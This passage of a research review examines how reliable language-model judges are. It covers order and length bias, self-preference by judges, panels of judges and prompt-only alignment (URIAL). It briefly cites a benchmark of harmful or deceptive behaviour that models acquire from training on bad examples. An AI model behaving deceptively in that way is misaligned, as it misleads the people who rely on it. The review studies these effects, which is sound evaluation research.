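Researchers have tested the newest judges mostly on other kinds of work. In *PixelBench* (2026), three models and ten people judged pixel art. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the consensus order more closely than three of the ten people did, Claude Opus 5 more closely than one, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash more closely than none. Astra had a higher reasoning setting than the other two, so the comparison between the models is not quite fair.

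*BlenderWorld* (2026) shows how much agreement depends on the difficulty of the pairs. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 83% of pairs of 3D scenes and objects. On the 70 pairs that the judges had scored similarly, it agreed with the majority on 69%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on 56%.

A newer judge may also be stricter than people where an older one was more lenient. *EJAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for questions about data centres and the environment, includes a check of whether sources supported 185 claims. The human raters marked 9.5% as unsupported, GPT-4o 3.8% and GPT-6 Astra 13.5%. Of the 18 claims that only Astra marked, both human raters had accepted 15. But 11 of those 15 involved the same issue, so a single difference in interpretation might explain much of the disagreement.

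### Agreement with itself

To test repeatability, an evaluator gives the judge the same input several times. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero through one cloud service. About 5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts still flipped on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. On the items where its verdict changed at all, the rate was about 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%.

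Flips like these often cancel out over hundreds of prompts. When Gemini was the judge, the top three models, the top five and so on were the same in all ten runs, though some adjacent models lower in the ranking swapped places. With the less stable Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the comparisons between runs of the same judge.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives an example of errors that repetition can't average out. Two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with one another. Llama, the more consistent judge, was also the less accurate, and its scores were 23 points too high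 on average.

Both judges are old and small, and the answers came from a tiny model, so these correlations don't apply to current judges. But Norman and colleagues saw a similar pattern in some larger and newer models. Of the 17 judges whose repeatability they measured on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B (0.992 out of 1) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988) were the most repeatable, and they also had the two strongest preferences for one position. High repeatability doesn't require such a bias, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the third most repeatable and had only a weak one.

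Agreement among several judges can be misleading too. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, found that three model judges ranked the experimental settings in the same order but did not match the human annotators' scores well. It concludes that the judges shared their own scoring pattern. Adding judges with the same tendencies makes a result look more reliable without making it more accurate.

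### Order effects

The usual test for an order effect is to show the judge the same two answers twice, swapping their positions. A judge that ignores order picks the same answer both times. One that always picks the same position contradicts itself on every pair. If a judge guesses, choosing the first position with probability q, it contradicts itself with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This is 50% when both positions are equally likely, and more than that for any other value of q.

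In the AlignEval study, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) gave contradictory verdicts on 58.3% of AlpacaEval pairs and 50.7% of Arena-Hard pairs when the two answers swapped positions. They suggest that some answers were too similar for an objective preference and that on other pairs the verdicts were effectively random. But if position had no effect, random verdicts would produce contradictions on at most 50% of pairs, and only if every verdict were random. The AlpacaEval figure therefore means that position decided many of the verdicts.

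Not every test produces rates this high. Norman and colleagues found that swapping the order changed 3.5% to 18.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench, depending on the judge. The rate for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, was 12.7%. Norman and colleagues let judges call a tie, while GPT-4o had to choose a winner in the AlignEval study. Many MT-Bench pairs also come from models of very different strength, which makes the choice easier. On JudgeBench, where the pairs are harder, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose to 38%.

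Some verdicts that change when the answers are swapped would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 changed 18.1% of its verdicts after a swap, and Qwen 3 8B changed 18.9%. But MiniMax's overall preference for one position was only 0.020, where 0 means none, while Qwen's was 0.192, so MiniMax's changes must have gone in both directions. MiniMax was also the least repeatable of the 17 judges, so many of its changes were probably noise. To separate noise from order effects, an evaluator has to repeat the judgments in the original order as well as in the swapped one.

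The position a judge prefers can depend on the layout of the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 news articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, they contradicted themselves on 24% to 53% of pairs. They tended to choose the second summary when the article came after the summaries, and most switched to the first when it came before. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, they favoured the summary next to the article.

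Zarei and colleagues think judges fall back on an answer's position when they can't find a difference in quality. Their study is recent, but its judges are older models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1). In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five judges two identical answers and allowed them to call a tie. Their preference for one position almost disappeared, which fits Zarei and colleagues' explanation.

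The same judge can show a strong order effect in one test and hardly any in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a small preference for one position in Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench results. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose the summary shown second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and the summary shown first in both orders for only one. The same model hardly ever changed its verdicts in Ayyagari's repeated runs.

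Claude Opus 4.6's sensitivity to order also varies between tests. Swapping the order changed only 3.8% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 2.2% on JudgeBench, among the lowest rates in the study. But it had one of the most visible order effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where judges had to choose between a machine-learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw. When Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, which suggests that it could find the flaw but that the order affected whether it did.

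Order also had effects in that study that a test of verdicts alone would not detect. Even when the Opus models and GPT-5.5 were right in both orders, they tended to be less confident and to reason for longer when the sound design came second.

An evaluator can judge every pair in both orders and count a contradiction as half a win for each model. This removes position bias, but the contradictory pairs then don't help show which model is better. With GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, only about 42% of the pairs would be left to separate the models. Judging everything twice also doubles the cost. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) suggests a possible saving, because a simple classifier could predict contradictions from the judge's internal activations after seeing only one order. That requires access to the activations, which users of proprietary judges don't have.

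### Length and layout

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts studies from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4 tended to favour longer answers of comparable quality. The AlpacaEval results described earlier, in which a request for detail nearly tripled a model's win rate, come from that period. Norman and colleagues report that the bias has since become very small, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges.

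Soumik's results are hard to square with this. Soumik made 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so that a fair judge should call a tie. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one. All five of Soumik's judges were also among Norman and colleagues' 21:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
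|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Since the judges are the same, improvements in newer models can't explain the difference. The method of measurement probably explains much of it. The MT-Bench pairs are ordinary answers that differ in accuracy, clarity and much else. If a judge relies on length only when the answers are otherwise equal, length will have little effect on these pairs but a large effect on padded pairs. The padded pairs are the more relevant test for comparing two similar models.

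The MT-Bench correlations are also suspiciously low. Length can be part of quality, so even an unbiased judge should show some positive correlation. The near-zero values for every judge may be due to the calculation as much as to the judges.

Some judges seem to have lost the bias toward longer answers. With only 50 pairs, the scores of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are too close to zero to show a preference either way. The others don't simply reward every longer answer. All five reliably recognised when the extra text mattered, preferring the complete version 88% to 100% of the time when Soumik cut answers short.

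Length had a clear effect in Zarei and colleagues' study, where the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. After the researchers made the models rewrite their summaries to a fixed length, the longer one still won 57%, with an average difference of about one word. A judge is unlikely to notice a single word, so the remaining advantage is probably due to content. Content may also explain some of the original advantage, since 13 extra words can hold another fact.

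Layout may now bias judges more than length does. Soumik gave the judges pairs with the same content, one in plain paragraphs and one with headings, lists and bold text. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while the fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A model that writes in plain paragraphs would therefore lose comparisons that people would call nearly even.

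Changes that readers would barely notice can alter a judge's score. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, rewrote answers in ways that should not affect the verdict and tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and a Claude 4.5 model. On most of their benchmarks, adding blank lines, spaces or indentation affected the judges more than paraphrasing did. Scores from 1 to 6 were more easily affected than yes-or-no verdicts. They used only about ten items per test, too few to rank the four judges reliably.

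### Whether elaborate procedures help

One way to try to reduce these errors is to give the judge a more elaborate procedure, such as listing criteria first or debating with copies of itself. In *ReIFE*, Liu and colleagues also compared 15 such procedures, using 25 open-weight models from 2024 or earlier as judges. The simplest procedure asks which answer is better and gives a few rules about format and bias. With it, the judges were right 66.2% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

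The most accurate procedure, at 67.9%, has the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them. Most of the complex procedures did worse than the simple question. Debates between several roles scored about 62%, and comparing several aspects of quality in one pass scored 60.8%. The prompts that AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use for their judges also did worse, at 59.4% and 64.8%. The choice of judge mattered far more than the procedure. With the simple question, accuracy ranged from about 50% for the smallest models to 84.5% for Llama 3.1 405B.

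One procedure shows the judge its own contradictory verdicts from the two orders and asks it to settle on one. This raised agreement between the orders from 46.0 to 86.5, on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 100. Accuracy rose only from 66.2% to 66.8%.

This can happen because Liu and colleagues average accuracy over both orders, so a contradictory pair counts as half right. Making the verdicts agree changes that pair's score from a half to one or zero. Accuracy therefore improves only if the judge settles on the better answer in more than half of such pairs, and these judges evidently did so in only slightly more than half.

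A judging procedure can also improve accuracy on ordinary answers but reduce it on deceptive ones. Judging each aspect of quality in a separate pass raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.1% on one set of ordinary pairs. On pairs designed to mislead the judge with an attractive answer that doesn't follow the instruction, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 42.3%, which is worse than guessing. The attractive answer probably does well on most aspects, such as clarity and depth, even though it fails on the most important one, following the instruction.

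Soumik's results with newer judges are more encouraging. One procedure combined step-by-step reasoning with five criteria, compared the answers in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. It raised agreement with human labels on MT-Bench by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve significantly. The human labels on MT-Bench include ties, unlike those in *ReIFE*, so recording a tie when the verdicts disagree can match the human label. This difference in labels can't fully explain the better results, because step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points.

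Zarei and colleagues also found that disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% when they let the judges answer "equal" and had them reflect on each criterion before deciding. They had no human labels for the summaries, so they couldn't tell whether the more consistent verdicts were also more accurate.

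## How the choice of judge changes the ranking of models

On CFBench, GPT-5.1 scored the same answers 25 points lower than GPT-4o did. This difference can change the ranking of models only if GPT-5.1 lowers some models' scores more than others', because an equal drop for every model leaves the order the same.

To keep the two cases apart, we can split the score that judge j gives to model m into four parts:

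score(j, m) = μ + aⱼ + bₘ + gⱼₘ

Here μ is the overall average, aⱼ is how generous judge j is in general (the judge effect), and bₘ is how well model m does with the average judge (the model effect). The last term, gⱼₘ, is the judge-model interaction, meaning whatever judge j gives to model m in particular. When one judge scores models A and B, μ and aⱼ cancel:

score(j, A) − score(j, B) = (b_A − b_B) + (gⱼ_A − gⱼ_B)

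Suppose model A averages 80 points across judges and model B averages 75. A judge that scores every model ten points lower gives them 70 and 65, which leaves their order unchanged. Another judge is no harsher than average overall but scores A three points below its average and B three points above, so B wins by 78 to 77. In general, a judge reverses the order of two models when it shifts the gap between them in the weaker model's favour by more than the stronger model's average lead.

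Pairwise comparisons remove the judge effect, because a judge's overall harshness doesn't affect which of two answers it prefers, but they don't remove the interaction between judge and model. This interaction can have many causes. For example, a judge may prefer headings and bold text, which helps the models that use them. Researchers have mostly studied own-family preference, in which a judge favors models from its own family more than their quality justifies.

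### Telling own-family preference from quality

If a Qwen judge often picks Qwen's answers, the judge may be biased or the answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations using four families of open-weight models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied both answers and a judge, but no judge evaluated its own answers. For each of 194 prompts, all four judges compared answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 × 6 × 2 × 4). If a judge's choice changed when the order was reversed, the pair counted as a tie.

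A judge's support for a family is the average share of the vote that the judge gives to that family's answers. Each judge's four support figures add up to 2, because the judge gives out exactly one vote in each comparison.

The obvious test compares the score a judge gives its own family with the average score it gives the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three families an average of 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004. By this test, the Qwen judge strongly favors its own family, while the Yi judge shows almost no bias.

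The formula above reveals the mistake. Every judge's support averages 0.5, so the judge effects are all zero. The model effects of the four families add up to zero, as do the interactions of any one judge. The other three families' effects therefore add up to −b, where b is the effect of the judge's own family, and the same goes for the interactions. If g is the judge's interaction with its own family, then

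support for own family − average support for the others = (b + g) + (b + g)/3 = 4/3 × (b + g)

The measure includes b, the quality of the family's answers, so it overstates the bias of judges from strong families and understates the bias of judges from weak ones. Across the four families, it correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the answers.

The better test holds the answers fixed and changes the judge. All four judges are then scoring the same family, so b cancels. The interactions with any one family also add up to zero across the judges, which leaves

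support from own judge − average support from the other judges = g + g/3 = 4/3 × g

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

(Llama's difference comes from unrounded figures.) The Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families equally, although they looked so different before. The average difference is 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4), which is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten, although the two quantities are not quite the same.

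The 6.7 points are the difference between a judge from the model's own family and three judges that each favour a rival. If every judge adds the same bonus to its own family, that bonus is three quarters of the difference, or about 5 points over a neutral judge. In a contest between Qwen and Yi, replacing the Qwen judge with the Yi judge would remove Qwen's bonus and give Yi one, moving the result by about 10 points and turning a 54–46 win for Qwen into a 44–56 loss.

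The direction of this effect is much more certain than its size. Awuni and colleagues repeated the analysis in 72 ways, varying the prompts, the size of the judges and the treatment of ties. The difference was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Without the Qwen judge, the difference fell to 3.7 points. Order effects probably hide part of the effect, because the judges gave contradictory verdicts on 55.4% of pairs, and a pair counted as a tie can't show a preference.

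The preference of Qwen's judge for Qwen's answers could still reflect real merits that the other judges don't detect. To test this, Awuni and colleagues had two annotators compare 400 of the pairs without knowing which models had written them. Controlling for the human verdicts hardly changed the estimated preference, which went from 0.370 to 0.382 on the scale of their regression. This is evidence against the explanation, but it is limited, because the annotators agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs and controlling for a noisy measure of quality can't remove all the influence of quality.

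### Familiar text

One possible cause is that judges give higher scores to text they would be likely to generate. A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, so Awuni and colleagues could measure how predictable each answer was to each judge. Tokens in answers from the judge's own family were about twice as probable, on average, as tokens in other answers. Adding predictability to the regression reduced the own-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

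That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. Models of one family may have learned similar standards for a good answer, which would make the text both predictable and preferred. Testing this would require making answers more predictable without changing their quality, which this study didn't do. The measurement also used only the first 400 characters of each answer.

Judges don't seem to need names to favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had judges rank medical answers that included their own, first without names and then with each answer labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. Judges favoured their own answers slightly less when they could see the names. Hiding the names, an obvious precaution, therefore does little against this bias.

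### Judges that rank their own answers

The medical study is the best evidence on recent models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven:

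rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from its own judge

A positive value means that a judge places its own answer closer to first than the others do. All eight judges had a positive value, and the average was 1.22 places. The average ranks below follow from the study's published figures:

| Model | Rank from its own judge | Rank from the other seven | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
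| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Judges favor their own answers enough to change the published order. With all eight judges included, GPT-5.6 Sol has an average rank of 4.30, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39 (lower is better). Excluding each model's verdict on itself puts Sonnet ahead, at about 4.5 to Sol's 4.7. Claude Opus 5 comes first either way, and the Qwen models stay near the bottom, where even the Qwen judges place their own answers.

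The rank biases do not fairly compare how biased the judges are. Opus could not have scored much above 0.97, since the other judges already ranked it second on average and no answer can rank above first. Some of that 0.97 may also come from the other judges' bias. If Opus's answers were the best, but each of the other judges put its own answer first and Opus's second, Opus would get a rank bias of 1 even if it judged fairly.

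Ansari and colleagues also calculated two other measures, which show how results can mislead when the judge effect or the model effect is not removed. The first is how often a judge ranks its own answer above a competitor's. Qwen 3.5 122B did so only 30% of the time and would look unbiased, but its answers were weak and the other judges ranked them even lower. The second compares the scores, from 0 to 5, that different judges give the same answer. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, which looks like a bias against itself. But it ranked them above 94% of the competition, so it presumably scored all answers harshly, and other models' answers even more so.

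The same models also ranked whole conversations from 200 consultations with a simulated patient. The average bias was only about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, so the size of self-preference evidently depends on the task. We don't yet know whether Sol overrates its own answers or the other judges underrate them, because Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting physicians' verdicts.

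With human scores, a study can compare each judge with something outside the panel. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had three trained people rate each of 5,364 answers from nine models on criteria such as completeness and helpfulness. They then fitted a formula that is roughly

judge's score = constant + dⱼ + kⱼ × human score + sⱼ (own answers only) + f (answers from relatives only)

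The term dⱼ is the judge effect, kⱼ is how closely the judge follows the human scores, sⱼ is the bonus for the judge's own answers, and f is the bonus for answers from other models in its family. For example, if kⱼ is 0.8, sⱼ is 0.25, and two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to the other.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a clear bonus, while two older Claude models gave theirs almost none. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small in absolute terms but comparable to the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so either model could plausibly have come first with itself as the judge.

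This method depends on the human scores capturing quality. If a judge scores long answers higher than people do, and also writes long answers itself, the formula counts the difference as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues added a term for length and got nearly the same estimates, but they couldn't do this for every feature of style.

*PRIMEAPE* also compares judges with people, and it suggests that a shared family name is a poor predictor of whether a judge will favour a model's answers. In nine of twelve combinations of a judge and a related model, the judge favoured the related answers by 5 to 11 points more than people and unrelated judges did. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured those of GPT-4, an older model in the same family, by 7. Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own answers.

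### Replacing the judge with a newer version

Developers withdraw old models, so a benchmark that uses a proprietary judge must eventually replace it. Every model's score may then change, even though the answers are the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) studied such replacements on four sets of answers with known labels. The judges were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7.

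Newer or larger judges were rarely clearly more accurate. Of 18 steps from one judge to the next, only two gave improvements that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and both were from the smallest Qwen3 to the second smallest. On LLMBar, a set of response pairs designed to mislead judges, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the largest Qwen3 was no more accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%).

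Yang and colleagues measured how often the judges were right, not how they ranked models, so their results don't show that an evaluator can safely swap one MiniMax release for the next. Two judges with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. If both are right on 85% of pairs, they may disagree on anywhere from none to 30% of them. An evaluator can rely on the ranking staying the same only if the new judge's mistakes don't favour particular models, which accuracy doesn't measure.

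The direct way to check how a new judge affects the ranking is to have the old and new judges score the same stored answers from several models. If all the models' scores shift by about the same amount, the new judge is stricter or more lenient overall, and old and new results can be linked by adjusting for the shift. If some models' scores shift much more than others, the old and new rankings measure somewhat different things. The check needs several models because a shift in one model's score could come from the new judge's overall strictness or from how it treats that model in particular.

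### Rewording the judge's instructions

A judge can also change when its prompt is reworded, even if the model stays the same. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had a language model write four rewordings of each published judge prompt they used. For example, a prompt to judge whether a response was "understandable" became one to judge whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". People who compared the wordings mostly considered them the same task, with an average rating of 76 out of 100, although "easy to comprehend" arguably sets a higher bar than "understandable".

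To see whether wording changes the order, Subasic and colleagues ranked four models with one fixed judge under all five wordings. Kendall's correlation below is the average between the resulting rankings:

| Task and dataset | Kendall's correlation | Rewordings that changed the top model |
|---|---|---|
| General quality, everyday dialogues (DailyDialog) | 1.00 | 0 of 4 |
| General quality, dialogues with a persona | 0.80 | 2 of 4 |
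| Dialogue quality, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 1 of 4 |
| Summary quality, SummEval | 0.64 | 2 of 4 |
| Correct answers to questions, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 3 of 4 |

The first two rows both use the MT-Bench prompt. Rewording it never changed the order of the models on everyday dialogues, but half of the rewordings changed the winner on dialogues with a persona. A prompt that gives a stable ranking on one set of answers may therefore not do so on another.

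The ranking was least stable on SQuAD v2, even though its criterion, whether an answer is correct, is the clearest. This is surprising because individual correctness scores were more consistent across wordings than scores from the MT-Bench prompt (kappa 0.47 against 0.28, averaged over five judges). The distinction between the judge effect and the interaction can explain both results. A wording that makes the judge more generous to all models lowers the agreement between individual scores but does not change the ranking. On SQuAD v2, the four models may have been so close that a few changed verdicts reordered them. Each ranking used only 100 answers per model, which is too few to separate close models under any wording.

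One remedy is to use several wordings and keep only the verdicts that more than half of them produce. On three datasets with human scores, the verdicts kept this way had correlations of 0.55 to 0.63 with those scores, compared with 0.54 or 0.55 for a simple average over the wordings. Some of that gain probably comes from dropping answers on which the wordings disagreed, since those are likely to be the hard ones. On scales with more than two values, only 59% of cases had a majority. An evaluator who wants to rank models on every prompt would do better to publish the ranking under each wording.

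### When the order holds

Many rankings stay the same when the judge changes. The three judges in *UNSPECIFIC* ordered the models similarly, though one judge was stricter, and the best and worst models in the medical study stayed the same. The size of the gaps between models explains much of this.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark of how much harmful or deceptive behaviour eight open-weight models picked up from training on bad examples. This is a different sense of alignment from following instructions, but the judging problem is the same. Two judges from different families, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini, scored the answers, and the published result is the average of their scores.

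If two models' scores, averaged over the two judges, differ by D, one judge can reverse the published order only if the judges' own gaps differ by more than 2D. Ministral 3 14B scored 0.565, where 1 is the worst possible change, and Llama 3.3 70B came next with 0.306. With a gap of 0.259, the judges would have to differ by more than 0.518 for either to score Llama higher, which would require a very large interaction between judge and model. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.220 and 0.217, so a difference of just over 0.006 between the judges would be enough. Domingues and colleagues treat these two models as tied.

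The benchmark's design probably also helps, because each score is the change from the same model before the extra training, as measured by the same judge. If the Llama judge favours Llama 3.3's writing style, it should do so both before and after the training, so most of the bias should cancel out. The same applies when comparing versions of one model, as long as the training doesn't change the style that the judge favours.

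Clear criteria protect a ranking from a judge's bias less dependably than wide gaps between models do. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges favoured related models most on overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3), and least on safety (1.7). But people called 95% of the safety comparisons ties, so few had a human-chosen winner that a judge's preference could overturn. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found the opposite pattern for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which showed more self-preference on logical correctness than on most other criteria.

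In the medical study, giving judges five explicit criteria barely changed self-preference, which averaged 1.22 places with the criteria and 1.26 without them. The criteria mostly changed the order of answers that were already close. Rankings made with and without them agreed on 91.5% of pairs of answers but gave the same complete order for only 16% of the lists.

### Panels of judges

If one judge may be biased or mistaken, an obvious response is to ask several and take a majority vote. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of n judges has an error with variance v, and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

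v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent judges, r is 0 and the variance is v / n. A correlated panel is therefore worth as many independent judges as

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The first five judges alone were worth 1.96. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula approaches 1/r, about 2.6, as the panel grows.

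The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges on the actual panel were wrong on 51 pairs, which would almost never happen with independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

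These are sentence labels rather than ratings of answers, and some are debatable. But on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers, the correlation was slightly higher (0.44) and the panel was worth 1.99 votes. Its majority was right 92.7% of the time, against 95.5% for the best judge, but an evaluator would need some human labels to find out which judge is best.

The errors of judges from different model families were almost as correlated (about 0.39) as those of judges from the same family (about 0.44). The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different families. *PRIMEAPE* similarly found that its five best judges agreed with one another more than with people, and that their majority vote did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

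Running one judge repeatedly adds even less information. Yang and colleagues estimate correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts of the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar. At a correlation of 0.95, five runs are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes.

The effective-votes formula doesn't measure how reliable a ranking of models is. A mistake that affects all models equally doesn't change the ranking, and mistakes that fall on random models average out over many prompts. The main worry is that judges may favour models from their own family. A panel of judges from different families reduces this bias because they don't all favour the same family, even though they may make the same mistakes about which sentence follows from which. If one judge of three favours its own family by 5 points, the panel's average favours that family by 1.7 points.

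The mix of judges on a panel has to suit the models being compared. A panel of one GPT judge and one Claude judge may be fair between GPT and Claude models, but it puts a Gemini model at a disadvantage against both. Adding a Gemini judge solves this only if all three judges favour their own families equally. The medical study suggests they don't, since GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers up by almost three places and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved its own up by less than one.

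It is safer to leave out any judge related to either of the models being compared. For a close contest between a GPT model and a Claude model, that might mean using Gemini and Qwen models as judges, even if both are somewhat less accurate. Both judges may still be biased toward long or heavily formatted answers, and adding more model judges won't correct that. Someone has to check a sample of the verdicts against human verdicts.

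## Can a prompt replace instruction tuning? A verdict that depended on the test

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions and preferences. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tried using only a prompt instead in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), and concluded that with a strong base model it worked as well as the training or better. A year later, another team tested the method on a different benchmark and found that it usually fell short. Both results seem sound, since the teams measured different things on partly different models.

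### Three examples instead of training

The prompt, called URIAL, begins with rules that the assistant should be helpful, respectful and honest, write detailed and well-structured answers in an engaging tone, and avoid harmful content. Three example questions with answers follow, on common types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The first two answers open with a greeting, go through numbered points and end by offering more help. In the third, the assistant declines and suggests talking to someone or going to the authorities. The user's question comes last, and the base model continues the text by answering it. The whole prompt has about 670 words.

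The idea came from comparing Llama 2 7B with its tuned version. For each token in the tuned model's answers, Lin and colleagues checked how highly the base model ranked it. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello", "However" and safety warnings. These figures overstate the similarity somewhat, because the base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had written, and a different opening can lead to a different answer. But they suggested that a few examples of the right style in a prompt might be enough to replace tuning.

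To test this, Lin and colleagues put together 1,000 prompts from existing sets, including AlpacaEval (42%), MT-Bench (8%) and two collections of harmful requests (20%). GPT-4 rated the answers to ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to harmful requests for safety. The averages over all six were:

| Base model | No examples | URIAL | Maker's tuned version |
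|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The URIAL prompt outperformed tuning for the two stronger models, Mistral and Llama 2 70B. People who compared 100 pairs of answers also preferred URIAL's more often, but they rated 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama 2 70B pairs as ties.

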